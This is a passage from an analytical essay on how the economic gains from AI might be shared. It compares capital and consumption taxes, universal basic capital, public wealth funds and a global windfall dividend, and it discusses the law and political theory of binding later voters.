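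The token tax does badly because AI software eventually earns a shrinking share of income. At first, it might reduce inequality more than a capital tax would, since ownership of AI companies is even more concentrated than that of other wealth. Land and energy taxes are hard to avoid, but they can raise only limited revenue because natural resources earn less than 5% of income. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that governments cap the number of robots and computers, auction permits to build them and pay the proceeds to citizens. Permits would be harder to evade than a tax because companies would have to pay before building anything.

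UBC ranks first because it alone changes who owns the capital, and its payments grow automatically with the economy. A UBI funded by capital taxes can produce much the same incomes if the government keeps raising it in line with capital income. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to hide some of their profits and lobby for smaller UBI increases.

The same ten-person economy can be used to compare a capital tax with a consumption tax. AI has doubled its income to 200, the labour share is 40%, and one person owns 90% of the capital. With either tax, the government collects 30 and divides it equally. Everyone spends the same fraction of their income.

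| | The large owner | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 116 | 9.3 |
| Tax on consumption | 101.6 | 10.9 |
| Tax on capital income | 92 | 12 |

The capital tax does more for the other nine because it does not fall on their wages. This is the main point of disagreement with Korinek and Lockwood, who prefer consumption taxes in stage 1. The table assumes that total income stays at 200. Growiec and colleagues also leave out most of how people respond to taxes, but Korinek and Lockwood's main objection to a capital tax is its effect on saving.

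The economist Phil Trammell accepts that objection and would tax capital anyway. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that a flat consumption tax would let ownership become ever more concentrated among the people who save most, giving them power as well as income. Rich people might also delay spending in the hope that a later government would cut the tax.

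Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a capital tax would hurt workers for as long as their work still matters. If savers insist on a return of 4% after tax, a 20% tax means an investment must earn 5% before tax. Projects that would have earned 4.5% don't happen, so workers have less equipment and their wages fall. This would happen even if the tax were worldwide, because people could still spend their money instead of investing it. In the extreme case where savers accept nothing below 4%, wages eventually fall by more than the tax raises, since the abandoned projects would have supported wages but now yield no revenue.

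Savers are probably less rigid than that, and a tax on rents wouldn't have this effect at all. Albrecht's argument also weakens as the labour share falls, because there are fewer wages for a capital tax to reduce. Rents and consumption therefore look like better things to tax while most people still earn a living from work, and the case for taxing capital grows as fewer do. The papers disagree less about the end point, since Korinek and Lockwood also rely on capital taxes in stage 2.

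But by then capital may be much harder to tax. Trammell considers an investor who has equal amounts in two countries and, when one raises taxes, puts all new investment into the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much after roughly a decade. If self-replicating robot factories earn 100% a year, this takes less than a year.

### How much control do citizens get?

Trammell and Ho set aside the question of who pays, and order the schemes by how much control each gives citizens over the capital that supports them:

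- Philanthropy gives them none. They depend on the owners' willingness to give.
- UBI gives them a little, because they can vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies.
- A public wealth fund gives them more, because the state can also act as a shareholder on their behalf.
- UBC lets them receive shareholder dividends, and possibly vote, without going through the state.
- UBC with "kill switches" would let each person shut down, or even destroy, some valuable piece of equipment.

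Trammell and Ho admit that the last idea may sound cartoonish and would be very dangerous if done badly. They include it because citizens whose labour nobody needs can't threaten to strike, and the threat of switching off machines might be a substitute. They also recognise that control has several dimensions. A democratic fund that uses its votes aggressively might give citizens more influence over companies than they would have if each held a few shares.

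The order matters most when a government turns against the scheme. Suppose national income is $80,000 per person, and a government collects 10% of it, or $8,000 per person, every year for ten years. It could pay this out as cash, invest it in a public fund, or buy shares for each person. The fund and the shares earn 5% a year after inflation and pay out all of those earnings. After the ten years, a new government stops the scheme.

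| | Cash | Public fund | Personal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment in the first year | $8,000 | $400 | $400 |
| Payment in the tenth year | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Total paid over ten years | $80,000 | $22,000 | $22,000 |
| Assets each person owns at the end | Only what they saved | None | $80,000 |
| Yearly payment afterwards | None | Up to $4,000, if the new government allows it | $4,000 |

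If a new government ends the policy, cash payments stop. A fund would still hold $80,000 per person, but the government could spend the income on something else, much as Alaska's governor halved the dividend in 2016 without touching the fund's principal. If the policy gave people personal shares, the government would stop buying new ones, but people would keep the ones they already had. To take them back, it would have to tax or confiscate private property, which is usually harder than cancelling a payment.

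In return for this security, people receive much less money at the start. Someone who loses her job in the first year needs the $8,000 in cash, and $400 from shares would be little help. After the scheme ends, a shareholder would need another 14 and a half years of payments to match the cash total, though she would still own the shares. Paying the full $8,000 a year from investment income alone would require $160,000 invested per person, or twenty years of contributions. A government that expected AI to destroy jobs quickly would therefore need to start with cash payments while it built up people's share ownership.

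People could use their cash to buy shares themselves, so it isn't obvious why the state should do it for them. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons. People may save too little because they are used to being able to live off their work. A large investor can manage money more cheaply than millions of small ones. And widespread ownership may protect everybody by preventing a few rich people from dominating the rest. The last reason is the most important for UBC, because it could justify stopping people from selling their shares even when selling would suit them.

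Berggruen and Gardels also argue, in *Universal Basic Capital*, that UBI would divide society into givers and takers, while shared ownership would give everyone a stake in the same success. They may be partly right, but the distinction is less sharp than they suggest. Unless companies donate the shares, somebody has to pay for them, and taxpayers may resent buying shares for other people as much as they resent giving them cash.

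### Will people keep their shares, and will they have enough?

The most obvious objection to UBC is that people will sell their shares. Someone behind on the rent has good reason to sell, and the shares would gradually return to the people who already own most of them. Growiec and colleagues conclude that nobody should be able to transfer or accumulate UBC holdings, because otherwise the scheme would stop reducing income inequality. The government would presumably also have to ban borrowing against future dividends, as American law does for Social Security payments.

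These rules would work, but they make the shares less like property. An owner who can't sell, borrow against or bequeath her shares has little more than a right to a payment that rises and falls with company profits. That is close to a UBI funded by capital income, except that the right is in her name. One compromise would let people sell a small fraction each year, which would help in an emergency and leave most of the capital in place.

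People may also invest badly, and the simplest remedy is to make the choice for them. A UBC scheme could put everyone into a broad index fund by default, and the US government's Thrift Savings Plan already has professionals managing about seven million accounts for federal employees. But an index fund wouldn't give people access to companies that haven't listed their shares, such as OpenAI. Trammell reports that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and the fastest-growing companies are often private. A public fund could buy stakes in these companies and divide them among personal accounts, although citizens would then depend on the state's managers again.

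The most serious objection to personal shares is that people will own too little for them to matter. In July 2025, Congress created investment accounts for American children, each starting with $1,000 from the government. The money is invested in large listed companies and can't be withdrawn before the child turns 18. At a return of 5% after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 in 18 years, which would then earn $120 a year. Families may add up to $5,000 a year, and a child whose parents always added the maximum would have about $143,000. The accounts could therefore widen gaps in wealth, even though the government gives every child the same amount.

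Berggruen and Gardels recognise that voluntary saving schemes mainly help people who can afford to save, and cite a survey in which half of Americans had less than $500 in savings. They admire Australia's compulsory pension accounts, which hold nearly $4.2 trillion, but contributions come through employers and would stop if AI took the jobs. For people without jobs, they suggest that technology companies pay for the public's data. They describe a 1% tax on data-dependent revenue in California that would have raised $434 million a year based on 2021 figures, or about $11 per Californian. Higher rates and the growth of AI would increase that, but personal shares large enough to replace wages would need taxes or donated equity on the same scale as a generous UBI.

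## A dividend for people outside the AI-producing countries

The taxes and share schemes described so far suit governments that can reach AI companies, their computers or their owners. Most governments can reach few of these. *Position* (2026), a paper on token taxes, notes that nearly all the leading developers and their data centres are in a handful of rich countries, which can decide how to tax them. People elsewhere use the products, and some of them wrote text that the models learned from, but their governments may have no way to collect a share of the profits. The US Senate bill would pay its dividend only to people in the United States.

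### What national schemes miss

Suppose a country's economy produces 100, of which 30 is profit from AI. If a foreign company owns the AI, residents have only 70 to live on. Growiec and colleagues note that foreign ownership can make the country look more equal even as it gets poorer, because the people who receive the profits live abroad.

Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* cites an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with $1.7 trillion going to the Global South outside China. That is 11% of the gain for roughly two-thirds of the world's people. PwC made the estimate in 2017, so it is a rough guide at best.

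It is less clear that most of the displaced workers will live in poor countries. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that AI will close off a common route out of poverty, which is to export goods made with cheap labour. Yelizarova expects companies to bring production home if robots undercut even the lowest wages. However, *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality* (Roy, 2026) reports a World Bank finding that the share of jobs generative AI might automate is over three times as high in rich countries as in poorer ones. These views could both be right, since generative AI mostly threatens office work and robots threaten factory work. A poor country could also lose jobs without automating anything, if its customers abroad lost their incomes and stopped buying.

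The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* gives a fairly hopeful account of cheap AI tools that work by text message or on basic phones. A farmer might gain more from a good weather forecast than from a small cheque. But the forecast would give her no share of AI profits, and some tools are risky to share. The Oxford paper *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* therefore combines technology transfer with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. Cash payments have an advantage here because nobody can use them to copy a dangerous model.

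### The Windfall Trust's proposal

The Windfall Trust is a nonprofit that began as a project of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology. The institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund that would belong to all of humanity, with a share for everyone born on earth. The fund would pay its income to the most economically vulnerable people first and eventually guarantee everyone a minimum income.

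Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the Trust, considers four sources of money and finds a weakness in each:

- Profit pledges: AI companies would sign a stronger version of the Windfall Clause, but they could still shift, hide or reinvest their profits.
- Shares: these would give the fund a legal claim that is harder to evade. The fund would have to acquire them early, though, before anyone knew whether developers, chipmakers or the companies using AI would gain most.
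- Charges on automation: AI developers would require companies that replace much of their workforce to pay into the fund, as a condition of using the best models. This works only if the developers act together and their customers comply.
- National taxes: governments would pass on part of what they collect from AI or capital, but they would find this hard to coordinate.

The charge on automation looks weakest, because developers would have to turn away paying customers, who could then run a model that anyone can download.

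Yelizarova thinks a crisis could make such a fund politically possible, as the Depression and the Second World War made it possible for 44 countries to agree in 1944 to create the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because those governments mainly set up lenders and received votes and access to loans in return for their money. Under a global dividend, some countries would pay people abroad and get much less back.

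She also wants each person to have a formal, lasting claim, unlike Alaskans, whose legislature can cut their dividend. Her model is the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, which pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. Tribal law protects the payments, and a trust holds children's money until they grow up. She describes Russia's privatisation after the fall of the Soviet Union as a warning, when many people who needed cash sold their vouchers for company shares cheaply to brokers. Yelizarova stresses public education as the remedy, but a ban on selling, like the one Growiec and colleagues recommend for personal shares, would probably protect people more reliably.

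Yelizarova says lawyers would have to find a way to give every person an enforceable stake, and she expects resistance from governments protecting their sovereignty and from the industries that would pay. The Future of Life Institute was still researching the legal structure, investment rules, payment formula, governance and funding when it began turning the project into a separate organisation in late 2024. The Trust now also works on national policy, and its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a collection of policies for governments and offers help with plans for particular countries.

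### What 1% of the world economy would buy

The world economy produces about $120 trillion a year, and the world has about 8.3 billion people. One per cent of that output is $1.2 trillion, or about $145 for each person. If the same money went only to the poorest tenth, 830 million people would receive about $1,446 each.

| Amount paid out in a year | Shared by everyone | Shared by the poorest tenth |
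|---|---|---|
| $10.8 billion (owed under the 2020 clause by a company with profits of 1% of GWP) | $1.30 | $13 |
| $350 billion (5% of the proposed US fund) | $42 | $422 |
| $1.2 trillion (1% of GWP) | $145 | $1,446 |

A payment of $1,446 is almost $4 a day over a year. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 a day, and a dollar buys more in most poor countries than in the United States. The largest sum in the table could therefore come close to ending extreme poverty if it reached the people below that line, whereas 40 cents a day for everyone would change few lives in rich countries.

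But paying for this would take an enormous windfall. Under the 2020 brackets, a single company would owe $1.2 trillion only if its profits reached about 6% of GWP, or $7.1 trillion a year. A fund that paid out 5% of its value each year would have to hold $24 trillion to provide the same amount. For any smaller sum, the case for paying the poorest people first is very strong.

Finding them is harder because many have no reliable record of their income. A strict cut-off would also be unfair to people just above it. Someone who lives on $2 a day would have nearly $6 after the payment, while a neighbour on $3.50 might get nothing. Yelizarova suggests starting with the poorest communities, which would reduce this problem if everyone in a chosen village were paid the same, but it would miss poor people who live in richer places.

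### Three distributors from 2020

O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three bodies that could receive money under a windfall clause. One of them is also called the Windfall Trust.

| Distributor | Who benefits | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund | People helped by the most cost-effective projects | Experts in fields such as health and economics |
| Windfall Trust (2020 sketch) | Every living person, or every adult, equally | Trustees |
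| AI for Good Fund | People helped by AI projects that serve the UN's development goals | An oversight body and specialist teams |
| Yelizarova's global dividend | The poorest first, then everyone | Not yet settled |

The Wellbeing Fund would probably do the most good per dollar. To prevent corruption, it could recruit managers from several countries, require more than one of them to approve each grant, and forbid them to favour their own country. It could also give an outside organisation the right to sue managers who neglect the fund's purpose. But the most effective projects are mostly in the poorest countries, and people elsewhere might object to getting nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest guaranteeing each country some money, perhaps in proportion to its population, which would make the fund more popular but less effective.

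The AI for Good Fund's oversight board would include governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives. A company could provide AI services instead of part of the cash it owed, if the fund's teams asked for them. Someone independent would have to price those services. Otherwise, the company could settle a large debt with cheap access to its own products.

The 2020 trust is closest to the global dividend, but its beneficiaries are equal from the start. If trustees paid only the poorest tenth for twenty years, the other nine-tenths might sue them for unequal treatment, so the trust's founding document would have to say that everyone owns an equal share of the fund but poorer people are paid first from its income. The 2020 sketch also allows the trust to buy the AI company or its assets, which would return some of the money to the company's investors. The purchase might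 require the consent of a majority of living beneficiaries, which would make it by far the largest vote ever held.

### Do people abroad have a right to a share?

Philosophers on both sides of this question accept that rich countries should help people in desperate need. They disagree about whether rich countries still owe anything to foreigners who have enough.

Charles Beitz, in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), extended Rawls's difference principle to the whole world. Rawls had applied it within a single society because its members cooperate and share the results. Beitz replied that trade and investment already tie countries together in the same way, so people choosing fair rules shouldn't know which country they will live in. He added that nobody deserves to have been born in a country rich in oil. That argument applies only loosely to AI models, which aren't natural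 resources, but the argument from cooperation fits them well. A model trained on writing from many countries and sold in most of them is a joint product, and on Beitz's view its profits should benefit the worst-off people anywhere.

Thomas Pogge relied on a duty that more people accept, the duty not to harm. He argued in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that rich countries impose trade, patent and lending rules that foreseeably keep people poor, and owe compensation for this. He proposed a "global resources dividend", a charge on the use or sale of natural resources that would raise about 1% of world income for the poor. Applying this argument to AI would require evidence that particular rules, such as copyright exemptions or tax laws that let profits leave a country untaxed, make poor people worse off than feasible alternatives would. That seems plausible for some rules.

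In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), Thomas Nagel argued that economic ties alone do not oblige countries to justify the inequality between them. He thought a state owes its citizens a justification for inequality because it forces them to obey laws it makes in their name, and no world government does this to everyone. On his view, Americans owe Kenyans humanitarian help and fair dealing, but not an equal share of an American company's profits. Critics such as A. J. Julius have objected that this lets a powerful state escape its duties by coercing foreigners without claiming to act for them. American controls on chip exports are a good test case, because they restrict what people abroad can build and those people have no vote on them.

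David Miller objects in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007) that nations should live with the results of their own choices. If one country invests in research and another chooses shorter working hours, equalising their incomes later would be unfair to the first. This argument supports letting AI-producing countries keep much of their gain. It is weaker when the other country was too poor to have that choice, and Miller also accepts duties to repair harm and a global minimum based on human rights.

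All four could therefore support paying the poorest tenth while the fund is small, though for different reasons. If AI made the world so rich that everyone reached the minimum, Nagel and Miller would see no general duty to keep paying, but Beitz would want the payments to continue for as long as they improved the position of the worst-off.

Public opinion may lean towards Beitz. *Built on Shared Knowledge*, a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries by the Collective Intelligence Project with the Windfall Trust, found that 46% wanted to share AI's benefits because AI is built on shared human knowledge. Another 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs, and 13% as payment for personal data. When asked which regions a fund should serve first, 64% chose the poorest, even if AI hadn't caused their poverty. Respondents needed reliable internet access, and 67% were under 35, so the survey probably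 reached very few of the people who would be paid first.

### Control without a world electorate

Voters can change a national dividend, but there is no world parliament, so control of a global fund would have to go to trustees, governments or the recipients themselves.

Trustees must follow the fund's founding document, and beneficiaries can sue them if they steal or waste the money. This makes the trustees accountable, but it doesn't put the fund under democratic control. If trustees decided in good faith to save most of the income for later generations, a court would probably let them, even if nearly every recipient wanted the money now. A farmer in Niger is also unlikely to sue a trustee in Switzerland, which is a good reason to fund an outside organisation to sue on her behalf.

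Governments could vote on the fund's rules, but every way of counting their votes has a serious drawback. With one vote per country, Tuvalu's 10,000 people would count as much as India's 1.4 billion. Votes in proportion to contributions would put the donors in charge, much as at the IMF, where the United States alone can block major decisions. Votes in proportion to population would give a great deal of power to unelected governments.

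Recipients could elect a council or vote locally on how to use the money. The Collective Intelligence Project found that 69% of respondents wanted a large representative council once a fund reached global scale, but only 34% wanted its members to be elected. Another 48% wanted them chosen for their expertise, and 11% wanted governments to appoint them.

Support for cash also depended on who would be spending the money. If AI automated many local jobs, 57% wanted free public services for their community and only 10% wanted cash. Asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash sent directly to people. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust their governments to provide them, and 56% said they distrusted their government. Local votes could help, since a village with a well-run clinic might choose differently from one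 where officials steal the medicine.

Under any of these arrangements, recipients might decide how all the money is spent, but they would have no say over how much comes in unless the fund owned enough assets to support itself. If the fund depends on American taxes, Congress sets the rate and can stop paying.

### What a country without AI giants can tax or own

Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, wants Britain to bargain for its own share. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help create private wealth. *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* (Byrne, 2026) lists grid connections, planning permission, research funding and government contracts among the state's contributions. Byrne cites a King's College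 London poll in which 65% of the British public expected AI's economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% expected them to be shared fairly.

Electricity may be Britain's best bargaining chip. Another 315 data-centre projects have applied for grid connections, though some applications are probably speculative. Byrne reports that companies such as Microsoft are being offered connection dates as late as 2033. If an earlier connection added £200 million to a data centre's value, its owner would still gain after giving the fund a stake worth £50 million. But if the owner could build in France for almost the same profit, Britain could ask for very little. The fund would also give ministers a reason to connect data centres ahead of housing estates that need the same power.

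Owning a stake in British data centres does not give the owner a stake in the American companies that rent them. The Institute for the Future of Work's *US politics is busy debating public AI ownership* (2026) argues that Senator Sanders's approach won't work in Britain, which doesn't have these companies to tax. The institute would first protect British workers' know-how, because standard contracts often let AI providers train models on how people do their jobs, and nobody can take that knowledge back. In LabourList (2026), the MP Anna Gelderd proposes licensing public data, such as health records, in return for royalties and sometimes shares. Lib Dem Voice's *A Liberal answer to artificial intelligence* suggests that companies contribute shares in exchange for using national computing infrastructure, or that regulation require the largest developers to contribute them.

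So far, Britain has only a small investment fund. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £60 million, less than £1 per person, for the Sovereign AI Fund to invest in British AI companies, but it did not promise a dividend.

Any country can buy shares in listed AI companies, as Norway's oil fund does, but it needs the money to pay the market price. It can also tax data centres on its territory and AI services sold to its residents. A sales tax can apply even if the seller has no office in the country, although customers may pay much of it through higher prices. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its technology companies' revenues.

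These options are worth most to countries that are already fairly rich. If 70 million people each spent $200 a year on foreign AI services, a 10% tax would raise $1.4 billion, or $20 per person. In a poor country where people spent $5 each, the same tax would raise 50 cents per person. Such a country may also have little spare electricity to offer and few public records that a company would pay to use.

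## Can a scheme secure what people are owed and leave later voters free?

A farmer in Niger whose payment came from American taxes would have the same problem as an Alaskan waiting for this year's dividend. The legislators who can improve the payment can also stop it. Many people want the money to be safe and the voters to be in charge, so it would be convenient if a scheme could protect the money and leave the decisions about it open. The reasoning would run like this:

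1. People are owed a share of the gains from AI now.
2. To secure that share, a government has to set wealth aside for them or give them title to it.
3. Later voters can still choose the rates, the recipients and the uses.
4. So a scheme can give people what they are owed without deciding for later voters.

The conclusion is the separation claim. If it were true, supporters of a dividend could entrench it without taking anything away from democracy.

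### Testing the premises

Someone who accepts Nozick's theory will probably reject the first premise, unless the share makes up for an earlier theft. Most other people accept some version of it but mean different things by "a share". If an AI company owes a novelist $5,000 for using her books, her claim fixes the amount and the recipient, so voters have little left to decide. On the sufficiency view, people are owed a minimum, and voters can decide what to do with anything above it.

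Setting wealth aside, as the second premise requires, is neither necessary nor sufficient to secure what people are owed. Norway's parliament could spend the oil fund by an ordinary vote but hasn't. Trammell and Ho point out that nearly every rich country makes large payments to old, disabled and destitute people, although employers don't place much value on their labour. Alaska's constitution did set wealth aside, but the governor still halved the dividend.

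The third premise is the most problematic. Each person's dividend is the value of the fund, times the yearly payout rate, times the share of the payout that goes to dividends, divided by the number of recipients. Protecting the fund keeps a government from spending the capital. But if voters control the payout rate, how the payout is used and who receives it, they can still reduce anyone's dividend to nothing.

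A law could guarantee each person a minimum, but that would leave voters less to allocate. The table starts from the US Senate bill's payout of $350 billion a year, or $1,029 per person.

| Guaranteed payment per person | Cost of the guarantee | Left for voters to allocate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $350 billion |
| $300 | $102 billion | $248 billion |
| $600 | $204 billion | $146 billion |
| $1,000 | $340 billion | $10 billion |

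A fall in share prices would first reduce the amounts in the last column. If prices fell by 25% and stayed there, the yearly payout would drop to $262.5 billion. A guarantee of $600 would then use up 78% of the payout, and the fund couldn't cover a guarantee of $1,000.

A government can therefore secure some of the money and let later voters decide how to use the rest, but it can't do both with the same dollar. The separation claim is stronger if the money belongs to the public jointly, because a fund that pays for hospitals in one decade and dividends in the next benefits its joint owners either way. The claim fails when each person is owed a share individually, because spending the money on hospitals doesn't pay the novelist what he or she is owed.

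### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson thought that no majority could rightly bind its successors. His *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789) starts from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Each generation may use the earth and enjoy what it yields, but has no power over it after death. Jefferson inferred that a majority's decisions bind people only while most of the adults who could have made them are alive. He calculated from French mortality tables that half the adults living at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years, and concluded that every law, constitution and public debt loses its force after that.

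Jefferson imagined that Louis XV's generation had borrowed from Genoese lenders to eat, drink and be merry, on terms that charged no interest for 19 years and then about 12.5% a year forever. He didn't think the next generations would owe the lenders anything. A government that borrowed against its AI shares to pay larger dividends today would do something similar, though it would leave its successors the shares.

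Jefferson argued that the power to repeal a law is not enough to leave later voters free, because factions capture legislatures, bribery corrupts them, and representation is unequal. A bad law can survive for years after most people have turned against it. An AI company that liked the terms of a sharing scheme would have a strong incentive to help keep it in force.

James Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790) that the living inherit what earlier people built on the earth as well as the earth itself, and he thought they owed something in return. Some debts, such as the cost of repelling an invasion, benefit both the living and future generations, and Madison thought the United States' debt at the time might mainly benefit posterity. His test was that the burdens one generation passes on should not exceed the benefits. A fund that gives later voters trillions of dollars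 in shares easily passes this test, even with some conditions attached. A perpetual promise of dividends with no assets behind it might not.

Madison also expected chaos as each expiry date approached. Most property rights depend on laws, so people who wanted to renew those laws would fight people who wanted to rewrite them, and nobody would invest much in the meantime. He preferred to assume that people tacitly accept a law if they don't object to it. This assumption favors whoever wrote the law, and it is least convincing when the law is hard to repeal.

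### Disagreement and temptation

Modern arguments about binding later voters often begin with Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political theorist Jon Elster starts from the common view that constitutions similarly protect a political community from its own predictable mistakes. For example, a legislature that knows it will want to raid a fund just before an election might take precautions while it is calm. Delays and supermajority rules give anger or panic time to pass.

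Stephen Holmes went further in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), arguing that some constraints make democracy possible. Voters can't govern themselves without rules about who votes, when, and what counts as winning, and a generation that had to settle those rules from scratch would have little time for anything else. This is a good argument for entrenching elections and free speech. It applies less obviously to a dividend, but it could be extended to one. If AI left most people dependent on a government payment, they might be afraid to vote against a government that could stop it. A secure minimum income would then protect democracy much as a secret ballot does. This argument supports guaranteeing people enough to live on, but gives no reason to entrench anything above that.

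The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998), rejects the comparison with Ulysses. Ulysses knew what he wanted and feared a temporary madness, whereas voters disagree about what justice requires even when they are calm. Waldron imagines a woman who settles on a religious faith after long doubt, locks up her theology books and gives a friend the key. Months later she has new doubts and asks for the key back. If the friend refuses, he is siding with her earlier opinion against her present one, rather than saving her from weakness.

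Waldron calls this lasting disagreement about rights and the common good part of the "circumstances of politics", as Whittington explains in *An Indispensable Feature* (2012). He accepts that people have rights. In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, he calls taking part in lawmaking "the right of rights" and finds it odd to trust people with rights but not with deciding what those rights are. He also doesn't think a popular vote makes a constraint democratic, since people could vote to install a dictator.

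Suppose that 55% of voters in 2028 want equal dividends and 45% would rather give the money to workers who lost their jobs. Both sides have respectable reasons. If the 55% write equal dividends into the constitution, they make their victory permanent even though the argument continues. Elster himself came to doubt how well the comparison with Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast, fits politics, because people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others.

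Whether it is justified to bind later voters therefore depends partly on what the binding guards against. Almost everyone in Alaska could agree that politicians shouldn't spend the oil fund's capital before an election, so it was sensible to protect the capital from that temptation. But Alaskans disagree about whether dividends matter more than schools, and a fixed formula would settle that question for people who haven't had their say. By this test, Alaska's constitution is roughly right to protect the capital and not the dividend, though this is hard on families who relied on the dividend.

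### How a majority binds its successors

An ordinary American law can't make itself permanent, because courts don't let one legislature bind the next. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, illustrate such an attempt with a law that bans bicycles from a park and allows only a two-thirds majority to lift the ban. In 1879 the US Supreme Court refused to hold Ohio to a law that had "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat. Congress therefore couldn't protect an AI dividend by writing a two-thirds rule for repeal into the Senate bill.

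Posner and Vermeule think the courts are wrong. A council could also keep bicycles out by replacing the park's smooth paths with gravel, which a later council would have to pay to remove. They ask why a voting rule should be considered undemocratic when nobody thinks gravel is. They also point out that entrenchment can be useful. For example, a government could borrow more cheaply if lenders knew that only a supermajority could cancel the debt. Similarly, a one-time levy on AI wealth would do less harm if investors could be sure it wouldn't happen again.

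The gravel example is less persuasive than it seems. A simple majority can vote to repave the path if it is willing to pay, but under a two-thirds rule a simple majority can't get what it wants, however much it is willing to pay. The legal scholars John Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky have defended the traditional rule on both policy and constitutional grounds.

A majority that wants to bind its successors has three main legal routes. It can amend the constitution, as Alaska did, or it can sign contracts or create property rights. Serkin's *Public Entrenchment through Private Law* shows that American local governments routinely use the last two.

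In 2008 Chicago leased 36,000 parking meters to a private company for 75 years in return for $1.16 billion, about $430 per meter for each year of the lease. The city got the money immediately, but a later council that wants to change parking rules to improve traffic or help local shops may have to compensate the company. Governments can usually break a contract, but they have to pay damages.

A negotiated deal in which AI companies give the government shares could leave later voters with less control over AI than if there had been no deal. An American government generally can't promise never to regulate, but courts may enforce a promise to compensate a company if the rules change. If a president obtained 5% of every AI company in return for such a promise, later voters could receive dividends but owe the companies large sums for every new safety law.

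Property rights can be even more binding. Lawmakers once treated public pensions as gifts they could withdraw, but courts have increasingly treated them as employees' contractual rights. A government can also give rights to an outsider. In *Entrenching Environmentalism*, Serkin describes a town that owned open land and gave a conservation charity the legal right to prevent building on it. This worked almost like a zoning law that nobody could repeal. The Windfall Clause's distributor would have a similar role, since it could hold a company to its promise even if later directors wanted to break it.

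Later governments can often undo such arrangements through eminent domain, the power to take property for public use in return for compensation. Vermont licensed a private toll bridge in 1795. Decades later, the town of Brattleboro took the bridge, ran a free public road over it, and paid the owners for the value of their licence.

A law can also become hard to repeal because of its political effects, without any special legal protection. Levinson and Sachs (2015) call this functional entrenchment, as opposed to formal entrenchment. A yearly cheque can become entrenched this way because millions of voters want to keep it. This protection is unreliable, however. In 2016, Alaska's governor vetoed about half the money for the state's yearly dividend.

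### The schemes compared

The table lists payments from those a later majority can change most easily to those it would find hardest to take back. The order in the middle is rough because private promises and public laws bind different people.

| Scheme | Whom it binds | What it fixes | What stays open | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's dividend | Nobody beyond the current year | Nothing | The amount | The yearly budget |
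| US Senate bill | AI companies and their shareholders | A public stake of half the shares | Whether to pay anything, and for what | An ordinary law; to stop payouts, Congress need only appropriate nothing |
| Cash funded by taxes | Taxpayers | The current rate and payment | Both, through a new law | An ordinary law |
| Norway's oil fund | Governments, by political agreement | A spending guideline of 3% | The uses, and exceptions to the guideline | A vote in parliament |
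| OpenAI's 2019 profit cap | The company and its investors | A maximum return for each investor | How the nonprofit spends its part | The nonprofit's agreement, as in 2025 |
| Windfall Clause | The company that signs | The payment formula | Taxes on the same profits | Agreement between the company and the distributor |
| Global dividend held in trust | The trustees | The terms of the founding document | Whatever those terms leave to the trustees | Whatever the document allows; donors can stop paying |
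| Alaska's protected principal | The legislature | The number of dollars saved | How to spend the earnings | Two-thirds of each house and a popular vote |
| Personal shares | Later governments | Each person's title | Taxes on the income, and any further grants | Compensation at market value, or heavy taxes |

A promise's legal form only partly indicates how secure it is. OpenAI's contractual profit cap disappeared within seven years, while Norway's informal guideline has lasted since 2001.

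Personal shares come last because taking them back requires money as well as votes. If 340 million Americans each held shares worth $80,000, the government would have to pay $27.2 trillion for them. It would gain control of the companies but no extra money to spend, since it would have paid what the shares were worth. Taxing the income from the shares would avoid this expense. If they paid each person $4,000 a year, a 50% tax would recover $2,000 of it without taking anyone's shares. Even personal shares therefore leave later voters considerable power over who gets the money.

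### What security is worth to the recipient

Suppose someone is due $1,000 at the end of every year and wants 5% more for each year she has to wait for money. If the payments are certain to continue forever, they are worth $20,000 to her today. If there is a 2% chance each year that voters cancel them for good, they are worth $14,000, and if the chance is 10%, only $6,000. The annual payment is the same size in all three cases, but she could sensibly plan her retirement around it only in the first.

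Voters make a recipient secure by giving up the chance to change their minds. Serkin describes three situations in which this becomes a serious disadvantage: the world turns out differently from what the government expected, people come to want something else, or the original deal was a giveaway that left the cost to others. He would weigh these disadvantages against the benefit of letting people rely on a promise. But he doubts that a government will weigh them fairly, because it enjoys the benefits now and leaves the disadvantages to its successors.

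The trade-off is a little less harsh than the example suggests, because voters who can cut a payment can also raise it. Someone who expects later voters to be more generous might prefer an unprotected dividend. People who fear they will soon lose their bargaining power have the best reason to want protection.

### Which claims need fixed terms?

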